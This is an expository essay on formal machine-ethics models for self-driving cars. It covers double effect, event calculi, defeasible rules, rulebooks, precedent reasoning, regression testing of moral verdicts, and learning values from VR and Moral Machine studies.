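They admit that their test is less intuitive when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. Suppose a car scratches its door while taking a patient to hospital. Deleting the car also deletes the patient's arrival, so the scratch counts as a means of getting there. If the scratch has any negative value, the doctrine forbids the trip.

Whether the two cases deserve different verdicts at all is a separate question. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study of trolley problems by Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices fitted double effect. But they also mention a scenario from that study in which both participants and most philosophers accept throwing a switch, even though doing so uses a harm as a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a *doctrine of triple effect* for such situations, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend the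 harm. Under that doctrine, the car may swerve in the means case if the model lists only the two people's survival as intended, but not if it also lists the bystander's death.

Evidence about human drivers may not transfer to self-driving cars either. In an experiment by Malle and colleagues, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite, people judged the same dilemma differently when a robot made the choice.

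### Plans that unfold in time

A HERA option consists of one action, but drivers combine actions, and the order can matter. If a car sounds its horn before it swerves, the bystander has a chance to jump clear. If it swerves first, the horn comes too late. A model has to record when each event happens to distinguish these plans.

The *event calculus* is a standard logic for reasoning about sequences of actions. It describes the world with facts that can change, called *fluents*, such as "the car is in the left lane". Once an event starts a fluent, it continues until another event ends it, so a modeller needn't state that the traffic light stays red while the car brakes. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia combined the event calculus with logic programming to formalise double effect. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, they deliberately avoided counterfactuals, which are claims about what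 would have happened otherwise.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own system also builds on the event calculus. They tested it on the two trolley cases, switching the track and pushing a bystander, with two people in danger instead of the usual five. The system permitted the switch and rejected the push, and the two actions differed only on the condition about using harm as a means.

The switch scenario required 39 formulas. Simulating it with and without the action took about 1.7 seconds, and checking the condition on means took another half-second. Computers have become faster since 2017, but the Munich planner chooses a new path ten times a second.

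As printed, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition on the overall balance adds up utilities over every moment until a chosen horizon, and a death counts as −1 at each moment. If prevented deaths count as gains, an action that saves two people but kills one scores 10 over ten moments and 100 over a hundred. A longer horizon therefore makes any fixed threshold easier to pass. They describe a longer horizon as making the doctrine stronger, which seems right for the condition on means but not for this one. A builder can avoid the problem by counting each death once.

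Planning software needs a definition of means that applies to whole plans. For a planner whose actions have preconditions and effects, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that one effect is a means to another if some step requires the first and a later step produces the second. This definition is easy to compute but too broad, because if one step requires a harm, that harm counts as a means to every benefit that later steps produce, even unrelated ones. In 2020, Lindner and colleagues extended the evaluation of single actions to action plans, and found that the amount of computation needed depends heavily on the moral principle being applied.

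A sequence can also contain a mistake. A car must not enter a junction on red, but if it does, it must clear the junction quickly. Some simple logics of obligation produce contradictions from such pairs of duties. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) warn that several systems, including those of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord and of Berreby and her colleagues, need significant simplifications to handle complex ethical theories, and that this could lead to dangerous behaviour in such cases. The warning may apply less to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who relate each obligation to a situation and report that this blocks the standard contradictions.

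### Intentions and beliefs about beliefs

HERA takes intentions from a list that the modeller writes, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive them from obligations. An agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it knows what situation it is in, has the obligation in that situation and believes that it does. In their trolley scenarios, the obligation is to save the two people.

An example with two self-driving systems shows why intentions matter. The systems have the same utilities and the same available actions. Each must hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. But one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect forbids the action for that system and permits it for the other. An observer who saw only the utilities and the actions could not tell the two systems apart.

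A builder who wants to check a system against double effect therefore needs access to its intentions and prohibitions. This is easy with a planner that has an explicit goal. A system that only maximises a reward has no separate goal to inspect, and if its workings are hidden, a builder who asks what it intends has to trust the answer. The builder can't infer intentions from utilities either. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most people don't intend to do it because they know they are unlikely to succeed.

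Some moral differences depend on what other people believe. Suppose one pedestrian steps onto a crossing because she thinks the car has detected her and will stop, and another steps out at the same distance without noticing the car. The positions and speeds are identical, but only the first pedestrian is relying on the car to stop, and only the second might jump back at the horn. In the first case, the model needs to represent both the pedestrian's belief that the car will stop and the car's information about that belief.

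Ordinary logic handles such statements badly because it lets equal terms replace each other. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective does know Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *deontic cognitive event calculus* blocks this replacement. It has operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation, each tied to an agent and a time, and one operator can contain another. Related versions have automated the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken.

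The calculus does not yet do everything the doctrine requires. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think double effect should also require that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but they leave this condition out because it needs difficult reasoning about counterfactuals. Their test also lies outside the calculus, so an agent inside the model cannot easily reason about whether somebody else's action passes it. The 2017 system cannot handle uncertainty, although *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a way to do so for calculi of this family. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) still only sketches an algorithm to automate parts of the calculus's proofs.

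### Noticing that a moral problem has arisen

All of these models start from a description in which somebody has already decided that there is a choice to make, that the bystander matters and that the colour of the car doesn't. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs distinguishes solving a well-formed moral problem from noticing that one has arisen and deciding what is relevant to it.

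The *frame problem* was originally the technical problem of how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. The event calculus solves it by assuming that a fluent holds until an event ends it. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how a reasoner can pick out the few relevant facts without examining all the others, and no logic of time solves that problem.

Suppose a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. A model that contains no person will let the car continue, because it includes nobody who could be harmed. A human driver slows down, because a child may be about to run after the ball. A rule about balls would cover this case but not similar ones, such as a dog's lead trailing from behind a van. The machine has to consider what somebody out of sight is likely to want and do, which requires some theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs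 and desires to others.

Existing systems mostly avoid this work. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main ones and found that their case studies either used very simple ways of establishing the morally relevant facts or had an "oracle" supply them. For example, the designers of an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons assumed that the system could identify targets accurately and gave it that information at the start of each test. Another system, ETHAN, reasoned explicitly about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, such as a possible collision between aircraft. Its designers assumed that its normal operation was acceptable. This saves effort, but another part of the machine then has to recognise the exception.

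The same difficulty affects the list of options. An early version of the Bristol laboratory's robot evaluated every possible action on a grid. A later version evaluated only a limited set that its control software had generated. Dennis and Fisher point out that this software was implicitly making ethical decisions, because the ethical part of the system could not choose an option it never received.

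Dennis and Fisher propose a separate reasoner for each ethical feature, each sending its output to a central arbiter. This makes sense because different features need different evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but a home-care robot would have to ask a smoker whether they know the risks and have chosen to take them. Like GenEth, the proposal still covers only features that somebody thought to include.

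### The cost of computing a verdict

Each addition also increases the number of calculations. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) works out how fast that number grows in the worst case. With *n* possible actions and known outcomes, choosing the best single action takes *n* evaluations. If the machine may combine actions, it has to evaluate 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. If their order also matters, the number grows roughly in proportion to *n*!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Four actions give 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, and ten give 1,023 combinations or 9,864,100 ordered plans, even if no action is repeated.

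| Added to the model | Worst-case cost | Practical restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with ordered actions | Grows roughly with *n*! | Limit the number of steps |
| Causes with probabilities | No fast general method, even for approximate answers | Use simple causal structures, such as chains |
| A world that the machine can only partly observe | No fast general method, and no method at all with an unlimited time horizon | Plan over a short, fixed period |
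| Beliefs about beliefs | Nˡ planning problems for N models of other agents and *l* levels | Stop after one or two levels |

(The entries about fast methods assume, as almost all computer scientists do, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.)

How hard a plan is to check depends on the moral principle as well as the model. Stenseke reports that, in the 2020 study of action plans, the time needed to check a plan against duty-based principles grew only in proportion to the plan's size. Checking principles of harm avoidance was much harder in the worst case, and checking utilitarianism was harder still. This is plausible because a program can check duties by comparing each step with a list of forbidden actions, but to check that a plan is the best one, it must establish that no other plan is better.

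Stenseke points out that a rule such as "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply if the machine can recognise X and Y is right whenever X occurs. Much of the work lies in meeting those two conditions, so rules don't necessarily save effort overall. Recognising X is the problem of relevance again.

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". That is reasonable if perfection means a guaranteed best answer to every moral problem, however large. It is less relevant to a car with a limited set of manoeuvres, because worst-case results concern what happens as problems grow, and Stenseke notes that small ones may remain manageable. HERA can settle the two brake-failure cases with a few recalculations.

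The restrictions in the table can greatly reduce the computation needed. Limiting plans to two steps reduces the number of ordered plans from 9,864,100 to 100. With four models of other agents, reducing the levels of belief from four to two cuts the number of planning problems from 256 to 16. Stopping at two levels may lose little, since Stenseke cites studies in which reasoning beyond the second level gave no notable advantage in some games, and an analysis of experiments in which people averaged 1.5 levels.

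Other approximations are riskier for a moral model. One algorithm estimates probabilities quickly if the causal model contains no probabilities close to zero. A driving model contains many, because serious collisions are rare, and the Munich planner's most effective limit on risk was 10⁻⁵. Even an approximation with a guaranteed maximum error may be far from the best answer. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best option is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. The builder has to decide whether that is good enough, which is a moral question, before the car is on the road.

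A builder can also do the slow reasoning in advance and store the result as a rule, such as braking in lane when there is no time to compare alternatives. Stenseke calls reliance on such rules "optimistic conservatism", because the machine follows them without checking whether another option would be better. Until the car can make that comparison in a fraction of a second, a stored rule is probably safer in emergencies. The builder can use the slower models during design to find situations where the rule gives the wrong verdict.

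## Keeping earlier verdicts sound as the model grows

Any of the additions described so far can change a verdict the model used to get right. Under the Pareto principle, for example, the model stopped requiring the car to brake for the pedestrian once a modeller counted the passenger's delay. After each addition, a builder needs to check which old verdicts have changed and whether each change is an improvement.

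### Leaving, refining and overturning a verdict

Enlarging the model can leave an old verdict unchanged, *refine* it, or *overturn* it. Refining a verdict makes it more specific without contradicting it. For example, a model that permitted both waiting behind a fallen branch and driving round it might now prefer driving round it. Overturning a verdict contradicts it, for example by forbidding an option that the model used to require, or permitting one that it used to forbid.

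When the model overturns an earlier verdict, the change is a correction if the people who judged the case would change their minds too. Suppose a panel approved of swerving because the next lane was described as empty, but sensor records later show a cyclist there. The panel would presumably withdraw its approval, so the model should change its verdict as well. The change is a fault if the panel would stand by its verdict, as anybody would in the case of the pedestrian and the late passenger.

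People sometimes change their minds without learning new facts, because a later case convinces them that they judged an earlier one carelessly. Changing the earlier verdict is then also a correction, but the builder has to ask people whether they have changed their minds, because a builder who assumes that the larger model is right can excuse any fault in it as moral progress.

### Splitting an option into finer ones

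A model can also overturn a verdict because its options were defined too coarsely. In an invented example, a car can brake, with an expected harm of 0.025, or swerve, with an expected harm of 0.020, so the model chooses to swerve. The builder then notices that a swerve can end at the kerb, with a harm of 0.005, or in the oncoming lane, with a harm of 0.050.

| How the model describes swerving | Harm of swerving | Harm of braking | Choice |
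|---|---|---|---|
| A single option | 0.020 | 0.025 | Swerve |
| Chance decides equally between kerb and oncoming lane | 0.0275 | 0.025 | Brake |
| The car chooses between kerb and oncoming lane | 0.005 at the kerb | 0.025 | Swerve to the kerb |

If the car can choose, the finer model refines the old verdict. If the outcome is left to chance, the finer model overturns that verdict because it changes the odds as well as adding detail. The old average of 0.020 implies that the car reaches the kerb two times in three, while the finer model uses a chance of one in two. Swerving is better than braking only if that chance is above five in nine, so the choice depends on which estimate is wrong. A builder who splits an option should therefore check that the parts average out to the old figure and, if they don't, find out why before accepting the new verdict.

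When the car controls which part of an option it gets, splitting the option can't make it look worse, because the best part is at least as good as the average. A winning option therefore still wins after it is split, but a losing option may overtake it. If the original estimate for swerving had been 0.0275, the coarse model would have braked and missed the safe path to the kerb. It is therefore a mistake to add detail only to the options the model already favours.

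Uneven detail also creates a bias. If the model divides swerving into twenty paths but leaves braking as one, there are twenty chances for a swerving path to get a harm estimate that is too low by accident, and the planner will tend to pick that path.

The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the underlying problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Nobody can list every option and outcome in advance, so people decide within a *small world*, a simplified description that lumps many situations together. An outcome in a small world, such as "the car has swerved", is itself the start of further choices and accidents. Savage found that a small world can be consistent and still give events different probabilities than a more detailed description would. A builder therefore can't discover that 0.020 is wrong by checking the coarse model for contradictions. Savage had no general rule for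 choosing a good small world and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) later proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a theory of what should stay fixed when people discover options or outcomes they had not thought of. Under this theory, people keep the values of familiar outcomes and the *ratios* between the probabilities of familiar events.

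Suppose the odds are two to one in favour of the kerb, and the builder discovers that the car might instead slide into a parked van, with a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.3. The expected harm of swerving is now 0.018 plus a tenth of the harm of hitting the van. Swerving still has a lower expected harm than braking as long as the harm of hitting the van is below 0.07.

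The theory gives a builder a sensible default, but it does not determine the 0.1. The fixed ratio can also be wrong. If the car might hit the van because of ice on the road, the ice probably also makes the oncoming lane more likely relative to the kerb.

### Rules with exceptions

Suppose a model contains the rule "do not cross the solid line", and the builder adds "do not hit a person". If the car can avoid somebody only by crossing the line, one rule forbids crossing and the other forbids staying in lane. In ordinary logic, this contradiction makes the model useless. *Defeasible rules* avoid the problem because a stronger rule or a recognised exception can override them. If protecting people has priority over respecting the line, the verdicts are:

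- The road is clear: the car stays in its lane.
- A person is ahead and the car can stop: the car brakes in its lane, which satisfies both rules.
- A person is ahead, the car cannot stop and the other lane is empty: the car crosses the line.

Adding the exception can't change the verdict in any case where nobody was at risk, because the exception's condition is false there. The builder needs to recheck only the cases where the condition is true.

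In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe how to collect such exceptions from lawyers, ethicists, users and others. They call the results SLEEC rules, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Their example is a robot that helps people dress. The team first identifies general principles, such as dignity. It then relates these to what the robot can do, writes preliminary rules, looks for concerns about them, finds and resolves conflicts, and finally adds exceptions. Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to settle every conflict, and accept that people may have to live with some.

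One of their rules concerns curtains. When the user tells the robot to open them, it should do so, *unless* the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, *unless* the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this pattern into ordinary logic by writing out each combination of conditions:

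```
asked, dressed                              →  open
asked, undressed, not highly distressed     →  keep closed and explain
asked, undressed, highly distressed         →  open
```

They also show that "unless" makes an exception to a rule without settling what happens in the exceptional case. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not imply that she misses it when she is in Rome, because she might attend remotely. "Do not cross the line unless a person would be hit" lifts the ban when a person would be hit, but does not require the car to cross. To get a verdict for the exceptional case, the builder has to add an "in which case" clause.

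The translation shows which verdicts a new exception can affect. An exception at the end of the curtain rule splits only the last line, so the verdicts from the first two lines stay the same. But the position also determines when the exception applies. Suppose the builder wants the curtains to stay closed whenever there is smoke outside. At the end of the rule, this exception covers only users who are undressed and highly distressed. If the builder puts it first, the exception for undressed users applies only when there is smoke, so on a day without smoke the robot opens the curtains on somebody who is undressed. It would be better to write a separate rule about smoke and give it priority.

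The builder then needs a way to assign priorities. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three common policies: preferring the most specific rule, the most recent one, or the one with the highest authority. These policies can conflict. For example, a carmaker's new exception for fallen branches is more specific and more recent than the traffic code, but the code has more authority.

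Their own system tracks what another person wants, so when two instructions cover exactly the same behaviour, the later one overrides the earlier. This is reasonable if your sister tells you not to help her cook and later asks for help, but it is risky for a moral model, because a careless update would replace a rule that people had good reasons for without anyone noticing.

Olson and colleagues also show that some apparent conflicts are harmless. A duty to cook does not imply a duty to cook vegetables, because cooking anything fulfils the first duty. Similarly, a duty to avoid the pedestrian does not imply a duty to swerve, so a later rule that makes swerving optional does not need priority over the duty to avoid the pedestrian.

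An exception can work by outweighing a reason or by cancelling it. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, call a consideration that reduces a reason's weight to zero an *undercutter*. The need to avoid a person in the road outweighs the reason not to cross a lane line, but that reason still counts, so the car should return to its lane as soon as it can. If road workers have replaced the line with temporary markings, the new markings undercut that reason, and the car need not hurry back. A model that records both cases only as "crossing permitted" will get later decisions wrong.

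Alcaraz and colleagues object that a pure priority order has no natural way to add reasons together. A builder who knows that one strong reason outranks each of two weaker ones still can't tell whether it outranks both combined.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly an outcome violates it. Some rules have priority over others, but the builder doesn't have to rank every pair. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule with higher priority.

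Suppose avoiding harm has priority over both respecting the line and avoiding delay, and the builder has not yet ranked the line against delay.

| Situation | Option | People harmed | Metres across the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person ahead, too late to stop | Cross the line | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Person ahead, too late to stop | Stay in lane | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch in the lane | Cross the line | 0 | 20 | 0 |
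| Branch in the lane | Wait | 0 | 0 | 600 |

The car crosses the line to save the person. Driving round the branch also means crossing the line, while waiting means a delay. Neither the rule against crossing nor the rule against delay overrides the other, so neither option is better. If the builder then gives the delay rule priority, the car drives round the branch, and if the line rule gets priority, the car waits. Either way, the car still crosses the line to save the person.

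Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it. These include ranking two previously unranked rules and adding a rule below all the others. A new rule at the bottom can't reverse an earlier verdict, because the better option did better on some rule that no higher rule overrode, and the new rule ranks too low to override it. Adding a rule at the top can reverse earlier verdicts. If the builder put "avoid damage to the car" above "avoid harm to people", the car might stop swerving for pedestrians.

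Slutsky tells Iowa State University that the law could set the base priorities and a manufacturer could later add its own, if these are consistent with the base. This seems a good division of labour for traffic, unless the law's own ranking is wrong.

Strict priorities also let trivial differences decide the verdict. If delay outranks the line, the car will cross to save a single second. The builder can prevent this by counting only delays of more than five seconds as violations. Harm needs similar treatment once the model includes risk. If the expected harm is 0.0180 for staying in lane and 0.0179 for crossing, a strict ranking makes the car cross to reduce expected harm by 0.0001. And because two estimates of harm are almost never exactly equal, lower-ranked rules would hardly ever matter. Rounding harm to coarser steps creates ties that those rules can break, but a small error near the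 edge of a step can then change the verdict.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that rulebooks still need explicit documentation at design time. A ranking does not record why one rule comes above another, so the builder should store each ranking with the judged case that supports it.

### Growing a model by precedent

Judges in common-law countries have long had to add decisions to a body of earlier ones without contradicting it. The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* makes this practice precise. Canavotto sets out its definitions in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. A situation consists of *factors*, each favouring one side or the other. A decision rests on a *reason*, meaning one or more factors that favour the winning side. The decision establishes that this reason, and any larger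 set of factors containing it, outranks every set of opposing factors present in the case. A new decision is permissible if the rankings it creates do not contradict the old ones.

In a driving version, the first decision is to cross a solid line because a person is ahead. "Person ahead" now outranks "solid line". Two later situations show how this constrains the model:

- A person is ahead, the line is solid and a cyclist is in the other lane. The model may stay in its lane because of the cyclist, which ranks the cyclist above the person and leaves the first ranking intact. It may not stay because of the line, since that would contradict the first decision.
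- A person is ahead, a branch also blocks the lane, and the line is solid. The model has to cross, because the line is the only factor against crossing and the person alone already outranks it.

The same verdict can be acceptable for one reason and unacceptable for another, so a builder has to store the reason for each judged case along with the verdict.

Under an older test from legal theory, a later court may add a condition to an earlier rule if the narrowed rule still supports the outcome of every case that relied on the original. For example, "Do not cross the solid line" can become "Do not cross the solid line unless a person would be hit" if no earlier case with a person at risk relied on the ban. Horty has shown that this test and the reason model allow the same decisions.

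This protection is limited, because a later decision-maker can distinguish a new situation from the old one by citing any new factor that favors the side that lost the earlier case. GenEth's added features have the same weakness, since someone determined to reach a verdict can usually find a difference to justify it.

Real collections of decisions also contain conflicts from the start. Suppose a car faces a blocked lane and a solid line, with an ambulance waiting behind it, and one ethicist lets it cross because the lane is blocked. In another case, a car faces a blocked lane and a solid line with a bend ahead, and a second ethicist makes it wait because of the solid line. The two disagree about whether a blocked lane outranks a solid line. Canavotto, developing a suggestion of Horty's, proposes that a new decision must not add any *new* inconsistency.

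If a later case has all four factors, the model is not allowed to wait because of the line alone. That decision would also rank the line above the blocked lane and the ambulance together, which would contradict the first ethicist on another point. The model is allowed to wait because of the line and the bend, or to cross because of the blocked lane and the ambulance. Canavotto proves that some decision is always permissible, however inconsistent the earlier ones are, and that the requirements on the model never contradict each other.

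She also makes the check practical with a method in which the number of comparisons grows with the number of past cases. With 100 decisions for each side, it needs at most 300 comparisons. A program that compared every possible pair of opposing reasons would have to examine 2²⁰ pairs, or about a million, if there were ten factors on each side.

A builder can change what old decisions require by regrouping the factors, even if the decisions themselves stay the same. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, illustrate this with two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions as binding. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor, and she handed in her homework but was inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and gives her ice cream because good behaviour at home matters more. Max made his bed but interrupted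 his teacher. Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack has to give him ice cream.

If the parents delete the two general concepts, Jo's decision establishes only that folding clothes outranks throwing toys and being inattentive. It doesn't apply to beds or interruptions, so Jack is free to refuse.

Deleting the concepts can also create requirements. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive, and Jo had judged that she behaved well both at home and at school. That decision doesn't rank home against school, but without the general concepts it ranks folding clothes above being inattentive. Any child who folds their clothes and is inattentive must then get ice cream, even if they didn't hand in their homework.

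A category such as "vulnerable road user" has the same effect in a driving model. If it covers pedestrians and cyclists, a decision about one can settle cases about the other. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on AI and law, objects that such intermediate concepts often come from the engineers who build the model and have no standing in law. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of the legal systems he discusses, but they are interested in moral reasoning more broadly. His objection is still a reason for builders to have ethicists approve the categories and to rerun the old cases whenever a category changes.

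*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) presents precedent as a way for a machine to acquire norms piece by piece from many people, and discusses a robot childminder as an application. The Viennese science fund WWTF describes a project by Horty and two colleagues that would combine this kind of case-based reasoning with automatic translation of large bodies of rules, such as traffic codes.

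### Changing contexts

Some verdicts should change with the situation and change back afterwards. People need light in the evening but not when they are asleep, so a smart home can learn to leave the lights off at night without changing its verdict about evenings. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, keeps these situational differences separate from the rest of the model.

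Their system, JUNO, has a default model and a list of *contexts*. Each context consists of a condition, such as "it is night", and the changes to make while that condition holds. In every reasoning cycle, JUNO starts again from the default model and applies the changes for all the contexts that currently hold, so no changes carry over from contexts that have ended. It then passes the result to HERA, the library that records causes.

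In one example, being able to see has a default value of +10 and using electricity has a value of −1, so turning on the lights when it is dark scores +9. The night context changes the value of seeing to 0, so turning on the lights scores −1 and the house leaves them off. A car could handle roadworks the same way, with a context that cancels the permanent lane markings until the car has passed the roadworks.

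Two contexts can hold at once, as when a fire breaks out at night. Dennis and colleagues require that if two contexts can overlap and both assign a number to the same value, the numbers match. A fire context that made seeing worth +10 would conflict with the night context, so the builder would have to restrict the night context to nights without a fire. However, this check can't detect an omission. If the fire context assigns no number to seeing, the two contexts are consistent, but the value of seeing stays at 0 during a fire. Unless the model also records that people need light to escape, it gives the house no reason to turn the lights on.

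Dennis and colleagues recheck the whole model after a change by running a program that explores every combination and sequence of contexts. Even ten independent contexts have 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone would test by hand. They proved that the house always evacuates eventually if it believes there is a fire, whether it reasons as a utilitarian or applies Kant's ban on using people merely as means. When a proof fails, the program returns a specific situation in which the requirement does not hold, so a user who has edited a context can see what went wrong. The requirement still has to be worded carefully, since "eventually" sets no deadline.

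### A moral regression suite

Software engineers keep a *regression suite*, a collection of old tests that they rerun after every change to a program. A builder can do the same with judged cases. Each entry should contain the scenario in plain language, its encoding, the verdict, the reason for it, and who gave it. After each change, the builder reruns every case and explains every difference. With changes discussed so far, the record might look like this:

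| Change | Case | Old verdict | New verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for people added to the line rule | Clear road, solid line | Stay in lane | Stay in lane | None needed |
| Delay given priority over the line | Branch in the lane | Neither option better | Drive round | Refinement |
| Swerving split into kerb and oncoming lane, with equal chances | Swerve or brake | Swerve | Brake | Correction, if driving tests support the equal chances |
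| Passenger's delay counted under the Pareto principle | Pedestrian ahead | Brake | Either permitted | Fault |

The builder must explain the change by citing either a fact that the old description left out or got wrong, or a judgement that people have withdrawn. "The total harm is now higher" is not enough, because it only repeats what the model calculated. If the builder can't find an explanation, the change should not go into the model.

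When the builder adds a feature such as "vehicle close behind", older cases like the original pedestrian case have no value for it. The people who judged that case may have imagined an empty road or may not have thought about it at all, so entering zero could misrepresent what they judged. If the feature could change the verdict, the builder should run the case with both values. If the verdicts differ, somebody has to judge each version separately.

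Splitting an option into more specific ones causes a smaller problem. A program that compares only names will report a reversed verdict when "swerve" becomes "swerve to the kerb", so the test suite must record which old option each new one came from.

It also helps to store how close each decision was. In the coarse model, swerving beat braking by 0.005. If a later change cuts that margin to 0.0005, a test that checks only the verdict will still pass, but the next small adjustment may reverse the verdict.

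Like GenEth's check for contradictions, the suite can't detect a mistake in a situation that nobody has judged. The builder should therefore add cases with each new exception, including one where its condition only just holds and one where it only just fails. For the solid line, these could include a person whom the car can barely avoid by braking, and another whom it can barely miss.

A test suite can also preserve old mistakes. If the first panel shared a prejudice, every attempt to remove it will look like a failed test. The builder can reduce this risk by separating the verdicts that nobody disputes, such as braking for the pedestrian, from those that rest on one panel's opinion. A change that overturns an undisputed verdict should stop the release. If the verdict is disputed, the panel, preferably with some new members, should judge the case again before seeing what the model chose.

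## Learning a moral model from many human judgements

Ethicists can judge only a small share of a model's possible scenarios. A builder can instead collect judgements from many ordinary people and have a program fit the model's weights to them, so nobody has to choose the weights by intuition. The builder still decides which scenarios people see, which answers they can give and what form the model takes, and these choices affect the result.

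### A single scale of value

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had participants wear a headset and drive a simulated car along a suburban road until two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane. They could change lanes until about 15 metres before impact but could not brake, so they had to hit one of the two. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and an empty lane served as a control. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. After excluding four of the 105 participants, the team had 909 choices for each time limit.

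They fitted three models to these choices. The pairing model has a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs. The obstacle model gives each obstacle one number, its "value of life". The cluster model has only five values, for empty lanes, objects, animals, humans and groups. All three also allow for a preference for one lane and for staying in the starting lane.

In the obstacle model, only the difference between two values matters. Leaving the lane terms aside, the chance of sparing A rather than B is:

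P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

The model gives a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so it predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. The table gives each model's accuracy on choices that were not used to fit it.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Accuracy, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
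| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pairing model can represent patterns that no single scale can. When people had four seconds to decide, the model fitted to their choices ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. But it had only about six choices per pair to learn from, so it also fitted noise in the data, and the simpler models predicted new choices better.

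Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that value-of-life models are a viable solution for real self-driving cars. The accuracy figures probably overstate how well these models work, because many of the pairs were easy, such as a person against an object. The results are less reassuring for hard comparisons, such as the man against the woman. The obstacle model gave the man a slightly higher value and predicted that drivers would sacrifice him 42% of the time, but they did so in four of the five direct comparisons. Five choices are too few to settle anything, but they show that we can infer little about choices between two people from an overall accuracy of 91%. The team also excluded three participants because they contradicted the model in more than half of their trials, which must have raised the accuracy a little.

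Time pressure made the choices less consistent. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials with four seconds to choose and in 12.0% with one second. The range of fitted values also halved. Sütfeld and colleagues cannot tell whether time pressure weakened people's preferences or made them press the wrong key more often.

A rough calculation suggests that pressing the wrong key could explain most of the difference. Suppose drivers prefer one obstacle 99% of the time. The recorded choices would favor it 96% of the time if 2.8% were reversed by mistake, and 87% of the time if 12% were. The fitted difference in value would fall from about 3.2 to 1.9 even though the drivers' preferences had not changed. A builder should therefore fit the model to the slower choices. The errors are a good reason not to copy split-second human reactions, but they do not show which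 values a car should use instead.

The way researchers present a dilemma can also affect how people respond. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment on pushing a bystander off a bridge in which about 10% of people endorsed the push in text, but up to 70% carried it out in virtual reality. Traffic dilemmas seem less sensitive to presentation. In two studies, *How does the method change what we measure?* found only minor differences between virtual reality and text. This is useful for someone building a moral model, because text surveys can reach far more people. A December 2025 review, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, treats driving as one of the main applications of virtual reality to practical moral choices.

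### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind ran on a website and is reported in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, visitors saw 13 accidents in which a car's brakes had failed. They chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, given who would die in each case. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

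For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other factors. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Almost 493,000 visitors filled in a survey about themselves, and none of the six traits it covered, such as gender, income or religious views, reversed any preference.

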